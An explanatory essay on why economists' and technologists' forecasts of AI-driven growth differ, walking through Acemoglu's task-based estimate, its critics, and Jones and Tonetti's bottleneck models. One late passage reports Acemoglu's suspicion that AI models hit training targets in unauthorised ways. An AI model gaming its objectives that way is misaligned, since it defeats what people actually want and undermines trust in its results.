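# Why economists and technologists disagree about the pace of technological change

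## Two professions and two sets of forecasts

Forecasts of a new technology's economic effects come mostly from two groups. Economists work from economic models and the record of past growth. Technologists (engineers, researchers, founders of technology companies) work from what the technology can do and how quickly it is improving. The labels are loose, and some people belong to both groups. The two groups have argued over factory automation, natural resources and energy. They now argue mostly about artificial intelligence, where their forecasts are very far apart.

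*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects the published forecasts. Most economists expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points a year to growth over roughly ten years, while most AI insiders expect it to add between 3 and 30. Cunningham has ties to both groups. According to METR's staff page *Tom Cunningham*, he has a doctorate in economics, used to work on OpenAI's economic research team, and now works at METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems.

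The insiders' figures often come from essays and passing remarks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to roughly 10 to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" raises the possibility of 30% a year or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to allow for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports that the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas open a September 2026 essay with these three examples, then argue that double-digit growth is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They read Douglas's remark as growth of 100% a year. That may be uncharitable, since an economy growing about 15% a year would double twice in a decade.

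But prominent insiders are not a fair sample of the people who work on AI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median forecast in all five groups was US economic growth of 2.5% a year, modestly above the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically project for the medium run and the 1.7% they project for the long run. The matching medians for economists and AI employees suggest that the hundredfold gaps lie more between particular forecasters than between the two professions.

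### What the forecasts measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces, and GDP growth is its yearly percentage change, adjusted for inflation. GDP can grow because more people work or because firms buy more machines, and neither requires a new technology. To isolate technology's contribution, economists usually look at total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a bakery doubles its staff and ovens and bakes twice as much bread, its TFP stays the same. Its TFP rises if it bakes more bread with the same staff and ovens. Many forecasts instead use labour productivity, which is output per hour of work and also rises when each baker gets more ovens.

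A standard piece of accounting links these measures:

growth of output = growth of TFP + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, roughly a third. Suppose firms invest enough to keep capital growing in step with output. The equation then rearranges to

growth of output per worker = growth of TFP ÷ (1 − α)

so one point of extra TFP growth becomes about 1.5 points of extra labour productivity growth. This is why a single forecast can appear as two different numbers. The OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, projected in 2024 that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to American TFP, and gave the same result as 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity.

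Cunningham's column of "annual excess growth" puts all these quantities, which cover several different parts of the world, side by side. A November 2025 draft has fourteen entries, ten of them at or below 1.5 points. The low entries include those of the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Goldman Sachs is at 1.5, and a Brookings Institution paper by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek is higher. The two largest figures come from simulations, one in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) and the other by the research group Epoch AI.

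| Forecast | Cunningham's figure, % a year | Quantity | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, April 2024 | 0.07 | TFP | United States |
| Penn Wharton, September 2025 | 0.15 | Productivity and GDP | United States |
| IMF, April 2025 | 0.2 | Productivity | Europe |
| ECB, March 2025 | 0.29 | TFP | Euro area |
| OECD, December 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | TFP | United States |
| Goldman Sachs, March 2023 | 1.5 | Labour productivity | United States |
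| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, May 2023 | 2.8 | Productivity and output | United States |
| Korinek and Suh, March 2024 | 18 | Total GDP growth | Model of an advanced economy |
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | 30 | Total growth of world output | World |

This mixing explains some of the gap, but not much. Converting TFP to labour productivity changes a figure by a factor of about 1.5. The choice of country can change it by a factor of two. In a later OECD study, the estimated gains in several large economies were up to 50% smaller than those in the United States and Britain. The last two rows are total growth rates, so a fair comparison subtracts the 2 or 3 percentage points of growth that would have happened anyway. After all these adjustments, the largest forecast in the table is still more than a hundred times the smallest.

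The figures in the bottom two rows also mean something different from the rest. The 18% forecast is conditional on machines becoming able to do every human task within twenty years. Korinek and Suh also simulate a business-as-usual scenario, in which growth stays close to its pace over the past century. As for the 30%, Ege Erdil, the lead author of Epoch AI's model, has written that he does not personally predict average growth of 30% in the United States over the next ten years. Cunningham quotes him as saying that he expects such growth to take longer.

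### Levels, rates and compounding

A technology can raise an economy's productivity once, or it can make productivity grow faster for a long time. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb to illustrate the one-off gain. Productivity growth rises while people are buying bulbs and returns to its old rate once everybody has them, but output per hour stays permanently higher. The paper's examples of longer-lived effects are the dynamo and the microscope. The dynamo is a general-purpose technology, which means that most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. The microscope made research more productive.

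The Brookings paper shows how much it matters whether AI raises productivity once or also makes it grow faster. It assumes that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work is about 60% of the economy, which together give an 18% gain in output, spread over ten years. Without AI, productivity growth of 1.5% a year would raise output per worker to about 1.35 times its starting level after twenty years. The one-off gain lifts that to about 1.59. If AI also speeds up innovation enough to add one percentage point a year to growth, the figure is about 1.93. By year twenty the extra point has contributed slightly more than the 18% gain, and its effect keeps compounding.

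AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's 0.71% and Korinek's 18%. But the 0.71% is a total for ten years, while the 18% is a yearly rate. Converting Acemoglu's figure to a yearly rate of about 0.07% makes the difference about 250-fold.

An economy whose output is 1 today and would grow at 2% a year without AI can illustrate what the yearly rates amount to.

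| Growth per year | Output after ten years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no AI effect) | 1.22 | 35 years |
| 2.07% (0.07 points added) | 1.23 | 34 years |
| 3.5% (1.5 points added) | 1.41 | 20 years |
| 10% | 2.6 | 7.3 years |
| 30% | 13.8 | 2.6 years |

The first two rows differ by about 0.7% of output after a decade, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary economic fluctuations. Adding 1.5 points to annual growth leaves the economy about 16% larger than it would otherwise have been, a gain that would delight most finance ministers. With 30% annual growth, it is eleven times larger. Claims about wealth can also be converted to growth rates. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports Moll and Imas's calculation that becoming ten times richer in fifteen years takes growth of 16.6% a year.

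These growth rates come without a start date. Technologists mostly forecast capability, or what a technology can do when tested. A growth forecast also has to account for diffusion, the spread of the technology through firms and households. Diffusion can lag far behind capability. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of horsepower in the American economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* Someone who understood the dynamo perfectly in 1882 could still have misjudged the timing of its economic effect by decades.

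### Hanson's diagnosis

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described this split in *The economics of brain emulations* (2009), well before the current argument over AI. He grants that technologists can foresee particular technologies in some detail, but says they rely on "amateur intuitions about the social world" to work out the consequences, so they have trouble telling which technologies will matter most. He thinks economists have the opposite weakness. They understand markets and institutions but rely on amateur intuitions about what is technically feasible, and much of what engineers think can be built seems silly to economists. Their long-range projections therefore leave out specific technologies and extend aggregate trends.

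Hanson's remedy is a division of labour in which economists take an engineering assumption as given and apply ordinary economics to it. He tried this on molecular manufacturing, the proposed technology of building goods atom by atom. In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, he argues that economists should not take sides in the technical dispute over whether it is possible. Mild versions are more likely, he writes, but economists already understand those fairly well, and radical versions would matter more if they happened.

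He therefore adds one assumption at a time. He first assumes that factories can place some atoms where people want them. Next, he assumes that general-purpose plants displace specialised ones, much as general-purpose computers displaced special-purpose signal processors. The plants then become small enough to sit in or near homes, and later cheap enough to leave idle most of the day, like home computers. Finally, he assumes that a plant can build a copy of itself in much less than a year.

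Each step has different economic effects. Once plants are cheap enough to leave idle, design, marketing and regulation account for most of the cost of goods, as they do for software and music. Self-copying plants could give whoever gets them first a large and sudden commercial or military advantage. Hanson reaches these conclusions without settling whether such plants are possible.

Hanson bases this diagnosis on his knowledge of both groups and offers no systematic evidence for it, but part of it can be tested. If economists forecast small effects because they doubt the technology, then economists who assume it will arrive should get large ones, and some do. In the late 1990s, Hanson built a growth model with machine intelligence in which growth rates rose tenfold or more. Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, gets his 18% from a fairly conventional model in which he and Suh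 assume full automation.

Korinek has since gone to work among the technologists at Anthropic, on leave from his university, to study how advanced AI could change the economy. He and his co-authors there built a model that covers the full range of published estimates, which they say "span orders of magnitude". *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sorts the estimates into three scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change. American GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher in these scenarios than it would be without AI, and in the extreme one growth reaches 15% a year. The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios, so we can't infer from the 15% figure how likely Korinek thinks the assumptions behind it are.

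Andrej Karpathy fits Hanson's account less well. As a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, he surely has a feel for the technology, yet he expects growth to stay on its trend of about 2%. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had looked for the effects of computers and mobile phones in the GDP figures and could not find them. He thinks such technologies improve and spread so gradually that their effects average out into the same exponential curve, and he expects the same of AI. Patel objected that AI that could truly replace a human worker would itself be labour, as if billions of extra people had joined the economy. Karpathy replied that computers had already been replacing labour for decades, but said he was willing to be convinced either way.

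80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that two months after that interview, Karpathy had reversed his low opinion of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. He had changed his mind about capability, which need not alter a forecast that rests on slow diffusion. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to start a team that uses its model Claude to speed up research on training new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). He had called that kind of self-improvement "business as usual" in the interview.

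In August 2026 Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen on whether the American economy will grow explosively. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms. MacAskill's side wins if American GDP per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The parties measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a slump would not count. At the odds they agreed, the break-even probability is 20%. Someone who puts the chance at 15% and someone who puts it at 25% could take opposite sides and both think they had a good bet. People can therefore bet against each other on explosive growth even if their beliefs are much closer together than 0.1 and 30 points a year.

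## The case for small gains, task by task

Most of the low forecasts come from one formula. An economist estimates the share of the economy's work that AI can make cheaper and multiplies it by the average savings on that work. One paper estimates a gain of 0.07 percentage points a year this way and another estimates 0.68, so economists using the same method can get results that differ about tenfold.

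### Hulten's theorem

The formula goes back to a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose billing accounts for 5% of a hospital's costs and new software makes billing 20% cheaper. The hospital can then do the same work for 1% less. Hulten showed that the same multiplication holds for a whole economy, as long as the improvement is small:

gain in TFP ≈ share of production affected × average cost saving there

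The theorem is useful because it lets an economist ignore many indirect effects. When billing gets cheaper, clerks move to other jobs and hospitals spend the savings elsewhere. But if markets work well, those clerks and that money were already about as productive in one place as in another, so moving a small amount of either adds very little.

A large improvement changes the shares. When the price of something collapses, people may buy so much more of it that its share of the economy grows, or they may spend the money on other things until its share is very small. The error from ignoring this can be modest. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, applies the multiplication to the three scenarios that Korinek and his co-authors at Anthropic published in 2026. In the extreme scenario it gives a TFP gain of 14.4% over six years, against 13.4%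 from their full model, which is a very small error compared with a tenfold disagreement.

### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) applied the theorem to generative AI. He had circulated a draft in April 2024, a few months before he shared the Nobel prize in economics.

He calculates each half of the formula by multiplying two numbers. The share of production affected is the share of tasks exposed to AI (roughly, those where AI could do most of the work) times the share of those tasks that firms will find profitable to automate within ten years. The cost saving is the percentage saved on labour times labour's share of the cost, because AI reduces spending on wages but not on buildings and machines.

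20% exposed × 23% profitable = 4.6% of tasks

27% saved on labour × 53.5% labour share = 14.4% of their cost

4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

That 0.66% is the total gain after ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, it is worth $200 billion a year by the end of that period. The total is small mainly because of the 4.6% share. Even if AI did all the labour in those tasks at no cost, the gain would be only about 2.5%.

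Acemoglu's result is quoted as three different figures. The early draft has 0.71%, which is what the formula gives with a labour share of 57%, and the later version has 0.66%. He then cuts the estimate to less than 0.53% to allow for tasks that are hard to learn. Easy-to-learn tasks, such as drafting a routine letter, have a fairly clear standard for a good result. Hard-to-learn tasks depend heavily on context and offer no objective measure of success for a model to learn from. Acemoglu argues that the early experiments mostly tested easy tasks, so their savings won't carry over in full to hard ones. Cutting the estimate from 0.66% to 0.53% is equivalent to reducing the average saving by about a fifth.

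Acemoglu puts the gain in GDP at 1% or 1.5% with the extra investment included (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*).

### Where the inputs come from

The 20% starts from ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who judged how much of each task in American occupations an AI could complete at high quality. They sorted the tasks into five categories and gave each category a score between 0 and 1 to make comparisons easier.

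Using those scores, Acemoglu and the Penn Wharton Budget Model both count a task as exposed if AI could do more than half of it, yet Acemoglu finds that 20% of the economy is exposed and Penn Wharton finds 40%. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), Penn Wharton's forecast, attributes the difference to how the two weight the categories.

| Share of the task AI could do | Eloundou score | Acemoglu's weight | Penn Wharton's weight |
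|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 50–90% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 90–99% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Acemoglu reads the score of 0.5 as a percentage, concludes that AI could do only half of the work in those tasks, and leaves them out. Arnon uses the category's definition and counts them at 70%, the middle of the range. He appears to be right about the definition. Putting 40% into Acemoglu's formula and changing nothing else doubles Acemoglu's forecast to 1.3% over ten years.

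The 23% comes from Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who studied computer vision, the kind of AI that interprets images. They found that, at the costs of the time, a vision system would save an employer more than it cost for only 23% of the vision tasks that AI could do in American firms. They chose vision because it had better cost data. Acemoglu applies the figure to generative AI, where the costs may be quite different. A factory that wants a camera to spot flaws in its own products usually has to pay someone to build and train the system, whereas a language model can already do many different tasks.

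The 27% is the average of two early studies. People doing basic professional writing gained 40% with ChatGPT in one, and customer service agents gained 14% with an AI assistant in the other. According to Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, Acemoglu left out a third study, in which programmers worked 56% faster, because he thought its task was too narrowly defined.

These percentages also don't all measure the same thing. An agent who handles 14% more chats an hour makes each chat about 12% cheaper, since 1 ÷ 1.14 is 0.88. Penn Wharton's 25% saving is an average from a wider and more mixed set of studies. One of them found that job applicants who used a résumé-writing tool were 8% more likely to be hired, which is hardly a cost saving.

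### The same formula with other inputs

Philippe Aghion, who shared the economics Nobel a year after Acemoglu, and his co-author Simon Bunel kept the formula and changed what went into it:

60% exposed × 50% profitable × 40% saved on labour × 57% labour share = 6.8%

That is about 0.68 points a year over ten years. Exposure is three times Acemoglu's figure, the profitable share 2.2 times and the saving 1.5 times, while the labour share is almost the same. None of these changes looks extreme by itself, but multiplied together they raise the estimate tenfold.

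The case for raising the profitable share is strong. Acemoglu applies costs from a single point in time to the end of a ten-year period, which assumes that AI gets no cheaper in the meantime. Svanberg and colleagues had themselves modelled falling costs. Aghion and Bunel combine those projections with an estimate that computing costs had been falling by 22% a year, and find that about half of the exposed tasks would be worth automating after ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80%.

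They put the programmers back in and get a higher average saving of 40%. That figure works out if customer service is counted at 25%, the level its gains reached after a few months, instead of 14%.

The case for tripling exposure is much weaker. The 60% comes from a study that rated the abilities workers need, such as comprehension or reasoning, rather than the tasks they do. A job can require an ability that AI has even if AI can't do the job's tasks. The 60% also isn't a share of GDP, though Aghion and Bunel assume the GDP share is similar. If they used Acemoglu's 20% and kept their other inputs the same, their forecast would fall to 0.23 points a year.

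They acknowledge how much their estimate depends on such choices. When they use the lowest and highest values they consider reasonable for each input, it ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 points. They add that even the middle of that range could be too high, because a few large companies control the data and computing power that AI needs and could keep out new competitors.

The OECD's forecast applies Acemoglu's approach industry by industry. According to an abstract quoted in *奇跡か伝説か?*, a Japanese blog post by himaginary (2025), the OECD economists combine task-level gains with measures of exposure to AI and arrive at 0.3 to 0.9 points of TFP growth a year. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects gains for 65 American industries and adds them up in a model of the whole economy. Gains are largest in knowledge-intensive services and smallest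 in manual work. The total is at most 0.9 points a year, about thirteen times Acemoglu's figure.

Arnon's estimate for Penn Wharton makes two changes of its own. It doubles exposure, as described above, and it adds a timetable. Acemoglu spreads his gain evenly over the decade. Because firms don't adopt technology evenly, Arnon fits adoption to the past spread of computers, the internet and cloud computing, which 40 to 50% of workers were using by the end of the first decade. With these changes, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025 and 0.09 in 2027. Its contribution peaks at 0.2 points in 2032, then fades as firms run out of tasks they can profitably hand over to AI. AI raises the level of TFP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075.

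This is a one-off gain, like the light bulb's, so a longer horizon doesn't rescue the large forecasts.

Penn Wharton and the OECD also differ on how the mix of industries will change. In Penn Wharton's projection, the industries most exposed to AI are growing fast, so they take up more of the economy and AI's contribution grows with them. The OECD economists allow for the opposite, known as the Baumol effect, in which spending shifts towards industries where productivity lags and total growth slows. The outcome depends on how easily cheap AI work can replace everything else.

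### What the method has going for it

Anyone who thinks 0.07 points is absurdly low has to say which of four numbers is wrong, and researchers can measure each one. An essay that forecasts 10% growth from the general power of AI is much harder to argue with, since it isn't clear what evidence would count against it. Acemoglu's forecast also ends in the mid-2030s, whereas no number of disappointing years would disprove a forecast that growth will take off "eventually."

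A total this small will be hard to confirm even then, but the inputs are easier to check. Surveys can count the tasks that firms hand to AI, and experiments can measure what the firms save.

The formula also shows what a large forecast requires. If AI spread to every task in the economy, including plumbing and childcare, and saved 27% on labour in each, as Acemoglu assumes, the total gain would be 14.4%. Over ten years that adds about 1.35 percentage points a year, slightly less than the 1.5 points that Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 for labour productivity growth. An assistant that saves people a quarter of their time cannot produce 10% annual growth, however widely they use it. Technologists who expect such growth have in mind AI that does whole jobs by itself, invents products or speeds up science. They need to argue for those effects directly, which many enthusiastic claims about AI at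 work fail to do.

### Inputs from 2023

The method's weakness is that its inputs describe the AI available at the time of measurement. The writing study used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT's original release in 2022, and Eloundou and colleagues made their ratings in 2023. A forecast for 2034 built on these numbers estimates how much the economy would gain from using the AI of 2023 profitably, which is narrower than what its title suggests.

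Better AI can raise three of the four inputs at once. It can do more tasks, it is worth using in more of them, and it saves more in each. Since the inputs multiply, doubling all three raises the result eightfold. That is also why comparisons between forecasts differ on which input matters most. Exposure accounts for the largest part of the gap between Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's. *AI Economics* (2026) puts Acemoglu's inputs and Anthropic's into the same formula and finds that the exposed share and the labour share are nearly identical, so the whole gap comes from the time saved per task.

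The table below changes Acemoglu's inputs step by step to show how far newer values could move his result. It borrows some values from the most recent published set, by Korinek and his co-authors, who chose them to describe scenarios and did not measure them. The table is an illustration, not a forecast. The labour share stays at 53.5% throughout.

| Inputs | Exposed | Profitable | Saved on labour | Total over ten years | Points a year |
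|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| With Penn Wharton's exposure | 40% | 23% | 27% | 1.3% | 0.13 |
| Computing also gets 22% cheaper each year | 40% | 50% | 27% | 2.9% | 0.28 |
| Saving also rises to the 2026 middle scenario | 40% | 50% | 36% | 3.9% | 0.38 |
| Extreme 2026 scenario for exposure and saving, computing costs halve each year | 50% | 80% | 55% | 11.8% | 1.1 |

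The fourth row seems a fair guess at what Acemoglu's method would give if he started today, and it is nearly six times his published figure. It could be too high. Firms tend to start with the tasks that are most rewarding to automate, so the average saving may fall as they automate more. And as Acemoglu says, savings measured in experiments with clear, self-contained tasks may be smaller in a real office.

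With generous values for every input, the gain in the bottom row is still only 1.1 points a year. Updating the inputs can raise Acemoglu's estimate to the level of Goldman Sachs's in 2023, but nowhere near 10 or 30%. Even in the extreme 2026 scenario, part of the 32% rise in GDP has to come from additional capital or labour rather than TFP.

The formula also omits new products and services, because it counts only the savings from cheaper ways of doing what people already do. Applied to the early internet, it would have included the savings on postage and catalogues but not the value of search engines. Arnon lists new products, changes in quality and effects on innovation among the things Penn Wharton's estimate does not cover. Aghion and Bunel say that their figure could be a lower bound, because AI may also help to produce ideas.

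*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, mainly objects that Acemoglu's paper promises to assess AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones, dismissing faster research in a single sentence. The critique argues that even a mild change in how scientists work, with more fields making advances through computation, could double productivity growth. It raises this possibility without estimating it, so it doesn't show that 0.66% is wrong as a measure of what Acemoglu set out to count. But it does show that the figure shouldn't be treated as an upper limit on what AI can add to growth, as it often is.

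### Acemoglu in 2026

Acemoglu's forecast has hardly changed after two and a half years of progress in AI. In April 2026 he rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that widespread automation would arrive within the next few years (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*). In June he still estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.55% over a decade and affect about 5% of tasks.

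He has explained the number more clearly over time, though. He told Lichtenberg that huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. He doubts that AGI is near. He thinks current models can't pick up on social cues or connect distant ideas, and that they fail where human judgment matters most. His small number therefore depends on a judgment about the technology as well as on Hulten's theorem. Somebody who expects AGI by 2030 could accept all of his economics and still reject his forecast.

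He also said that the real way for AI to complement people is through new tasks, where workers do things they could not do before. He gave the example of podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news. New tasks are one of the channels his formula cannot count, so the 0.55% figure leaves out the benefit he most hopes for.

In July he published an essay on AI and jobs, which appeared in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). He cites several studies that find no significant rise in productivity at firms that adopt AI, as well as the history of speech recognition. The program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was 95% accurate in 1997, but consumers got almost no benefit from it for two decades because of a corporate takeover, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems.

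He also expects AI to be able to replace less than 5% of work completely over the next ten years. This describes a much bigger change than the 4.6% from 2024, because in that calculation AI saves about a quarter of the labour in the affected tasks. If AI took over 5% of work completely, at negligible cost, the formula would give 2.7%, about four times the published figure.

In October 2026 Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter, and Joshua Gans, an economist who co-wrote the book *Prediction Machines*, answered them. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects both sides. Acemoglu first asks whether the problem is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence". He suspects that AI companies train their models to hit targets that can never fully capture what people want, and that the models then meet those targets in unauthorised ways. He calls the result "a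 brittle house of cards" that becomes more likely to collapse as people demand more of it. He proposes confining AI to safe uses.

Gans replies that a model can be both superintelligent and distorted, and that AI safety researchers have worried about that combination for years. He objects more strongly to the remedy of putting walls around AI, which he says would discourage experiments and leave the remaining ones to a few people. Most of today's uses would never have come about under such walls. He argues that societies can learn to manage distorted machines, as they have learned to live with distorted people.

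Acemoglu's second question is who should decide the direction of AI, and he wants democratic institutions, not experts, to decide. In arguing for this, he agrees that AI is "potentially very important and transformative". That view is compatible with his forecast of 0.07 points a year, which covers only one decade and only the tasks that people already do.

The dispute over confining AI to safe uses also bears on growth. If AI is as brittle as Acemoglu suspects, it will remain unable to do the hard-to-learn tasks, and his low estimate of savings is about right. The confinement he prefers would also limit the share of tasks AI affects, which would help make his forecast come true. New products would come from the experiments that Gans wants to protect, but the formula gives those products no value.

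## The case for slow acceleration, because production has bottlenecks

Acemoglu's estimate is small partly because he expects AI to take on few tasks. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, thinks machines may eventually do almost every task. He still expects growth to pick up slowly because of the tasks that people will keep doing in the meantime.

Jones illustrates production bottlenecks with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after record cold at launch made its O-rings, the rubber seals between parts of the rocket, brittle enough to leak. Better engines or computers would not have saved it. The accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model. Economists now call a task a "weak link" if it limits total output however well the other tasks are done. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) applies the idea to computing. A desktop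 computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Although a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, a person still has to decide which one to invert.

The same logic applies to harm, since breaking one link can stop the whole chain. Jones therefore thinks the damage from AI could arrive sooner than the gains, for example if somebody used it to hack the financial system.

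### What happens when a task becomes free

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put weak links into a task-based model, which treats production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. Christopher Tonetti is Jones's colleague at Stanford. Their model combines the tasks like this:

Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Y₁ is the output of the first task, and α₁ is that task's weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and an unlimited supply of one can't make up for a shortage of the rest.

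Suppose the first task becomes infinitely abundant. With σ below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, and infinity raised to a negative power is zero, so the first term drops out of the sum. In a competitive market each term's part of the sum equals the share of income that the task earns. If the first task used to earn a share s, the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its old size. Raising that to the outer power gives the effect on output:

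new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1, so output is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − s). Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. Making half of the economy's tasks free would double output, and making 99% of them free would multiply it by 100. Other values of σ give very different answers.

| Share of the economy that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
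|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.02 times | 1.08 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 100 times | 100 million times |

When σ reaches 1, a single free task makes output infinite. People quote the middle row, where σ is 0.2. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports from that row that replacing all cognitive labour, taken as 50% of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. With σ at 0.8, the same formula and the same 50% would give a sixteenfold gain.

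These examples understate the gains because the formula holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, as if the people who did the other tasks stopped working. If half of the economy's resources were freed and worked equally well elsewhere, the remaining tasks would have twice the resources, and output would double again. At σ = 0.2, output would then grow by a factor of 2.4 instead of 1.19. Programmers can't all become good electricians, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between. Jones and Tonetti's long-run simulations do let workers move between tasks.

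The 2% for software also covers only the work that software does today. If AI wrote programs that could do the work of accountants and designers, s would have to include their income too. The small share is a good reason not to expect too much from cheap code, but it is a poor guide to the effects of AI that replaces workers in other jobs.

### The evidence for σ

Nobody has measured σ directly across all the tasks in an economy. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues reviewed that literature and argue for an average of 0.3, while two other papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti settle on 0.3. They treat all of these estimates as upper limits because firms respond to cheap machines partly by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves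 are.

They also look at the share of income that goes to computing. Chips have about 50 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s. If computing could easily stand in for other inputs, its share should have grown as it became more abundant. The share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0%, as prices fell faster than use grew.

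This is good evidence that σ has been below 1 for computing. It is much weaker evidence that σ is 0.3 rather than, say, 0.6. It also comes from machines that mostly could not do a whole office job by themselves. The elasticity may not be constant, either. In *AI and Scale* (2026), a model of automation by computer vision, the elasticity between labour and AI starts above 1 and falls below it as automation spreads.

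Jones and Tonetti have also changed their value for the elasticity of substitution. They used 0.5 in January 2026 and 0.3 in version 0.4 of the paper, dated 29 March. A later version uses 0.2, according to the blog Bayesian Investor. One example in the paper assumes that cognitive work, counted as a third of GDP, becomes free. The resulting gain in GDP was 50% in the January version and a little under 20% in the March version. With a value of 0.2 and nothing else changed, it would be about 11%.

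### Baumol's cost disease

Weak links can also slow growth over time. The economist William Baumol used the example of a string quartet, which needs as many musicians and minutes to play Beethoven as it did two centuries ago. Factories have become far more productive since then and pay far higher wages. Orchestras have to pay more too, or their players would leave, so concerts become expensive relative to factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. It slows growth if people keep buying the things that have become relatively expensive, and the OECD's forecast allows for this drag.

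The drag on growth can be strong. Suppose an economy has σ = 0.5 and two groups of tasks that each earn half of all income at first. Machines do one group and get 10% better each year, people do the other and get 0.5% better, and neither ever takes over the other's tasks. Growth starts at a little over 5% a year and falls to 3.2% after ten years. After thirty years it is 1.1%, because the machines' tasks have become so cheap that they earn only 6% of income. If the machines improved faster, their share would fall faster too.

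When AI automates some tasks, the people who do the remaining ones can benefit. Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them because he expected them to become unnecessary, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and Jones argues that automating most of a job can raise the value of the rest. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car can do their whole job.

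### Seventy years of automation

The cost disease alone should have made American growth fade long ago. Jones and Tonetti think growth continued because machines kept taking over new tasks, and each takeover moved another part of the economy from slow productivity growth to fast productivity growth.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine costs no more than the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes in later years, as the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly doesn't. They argue that a graduate today is probably not much better than a graduate in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer, apart from the benefits of better nutrition.

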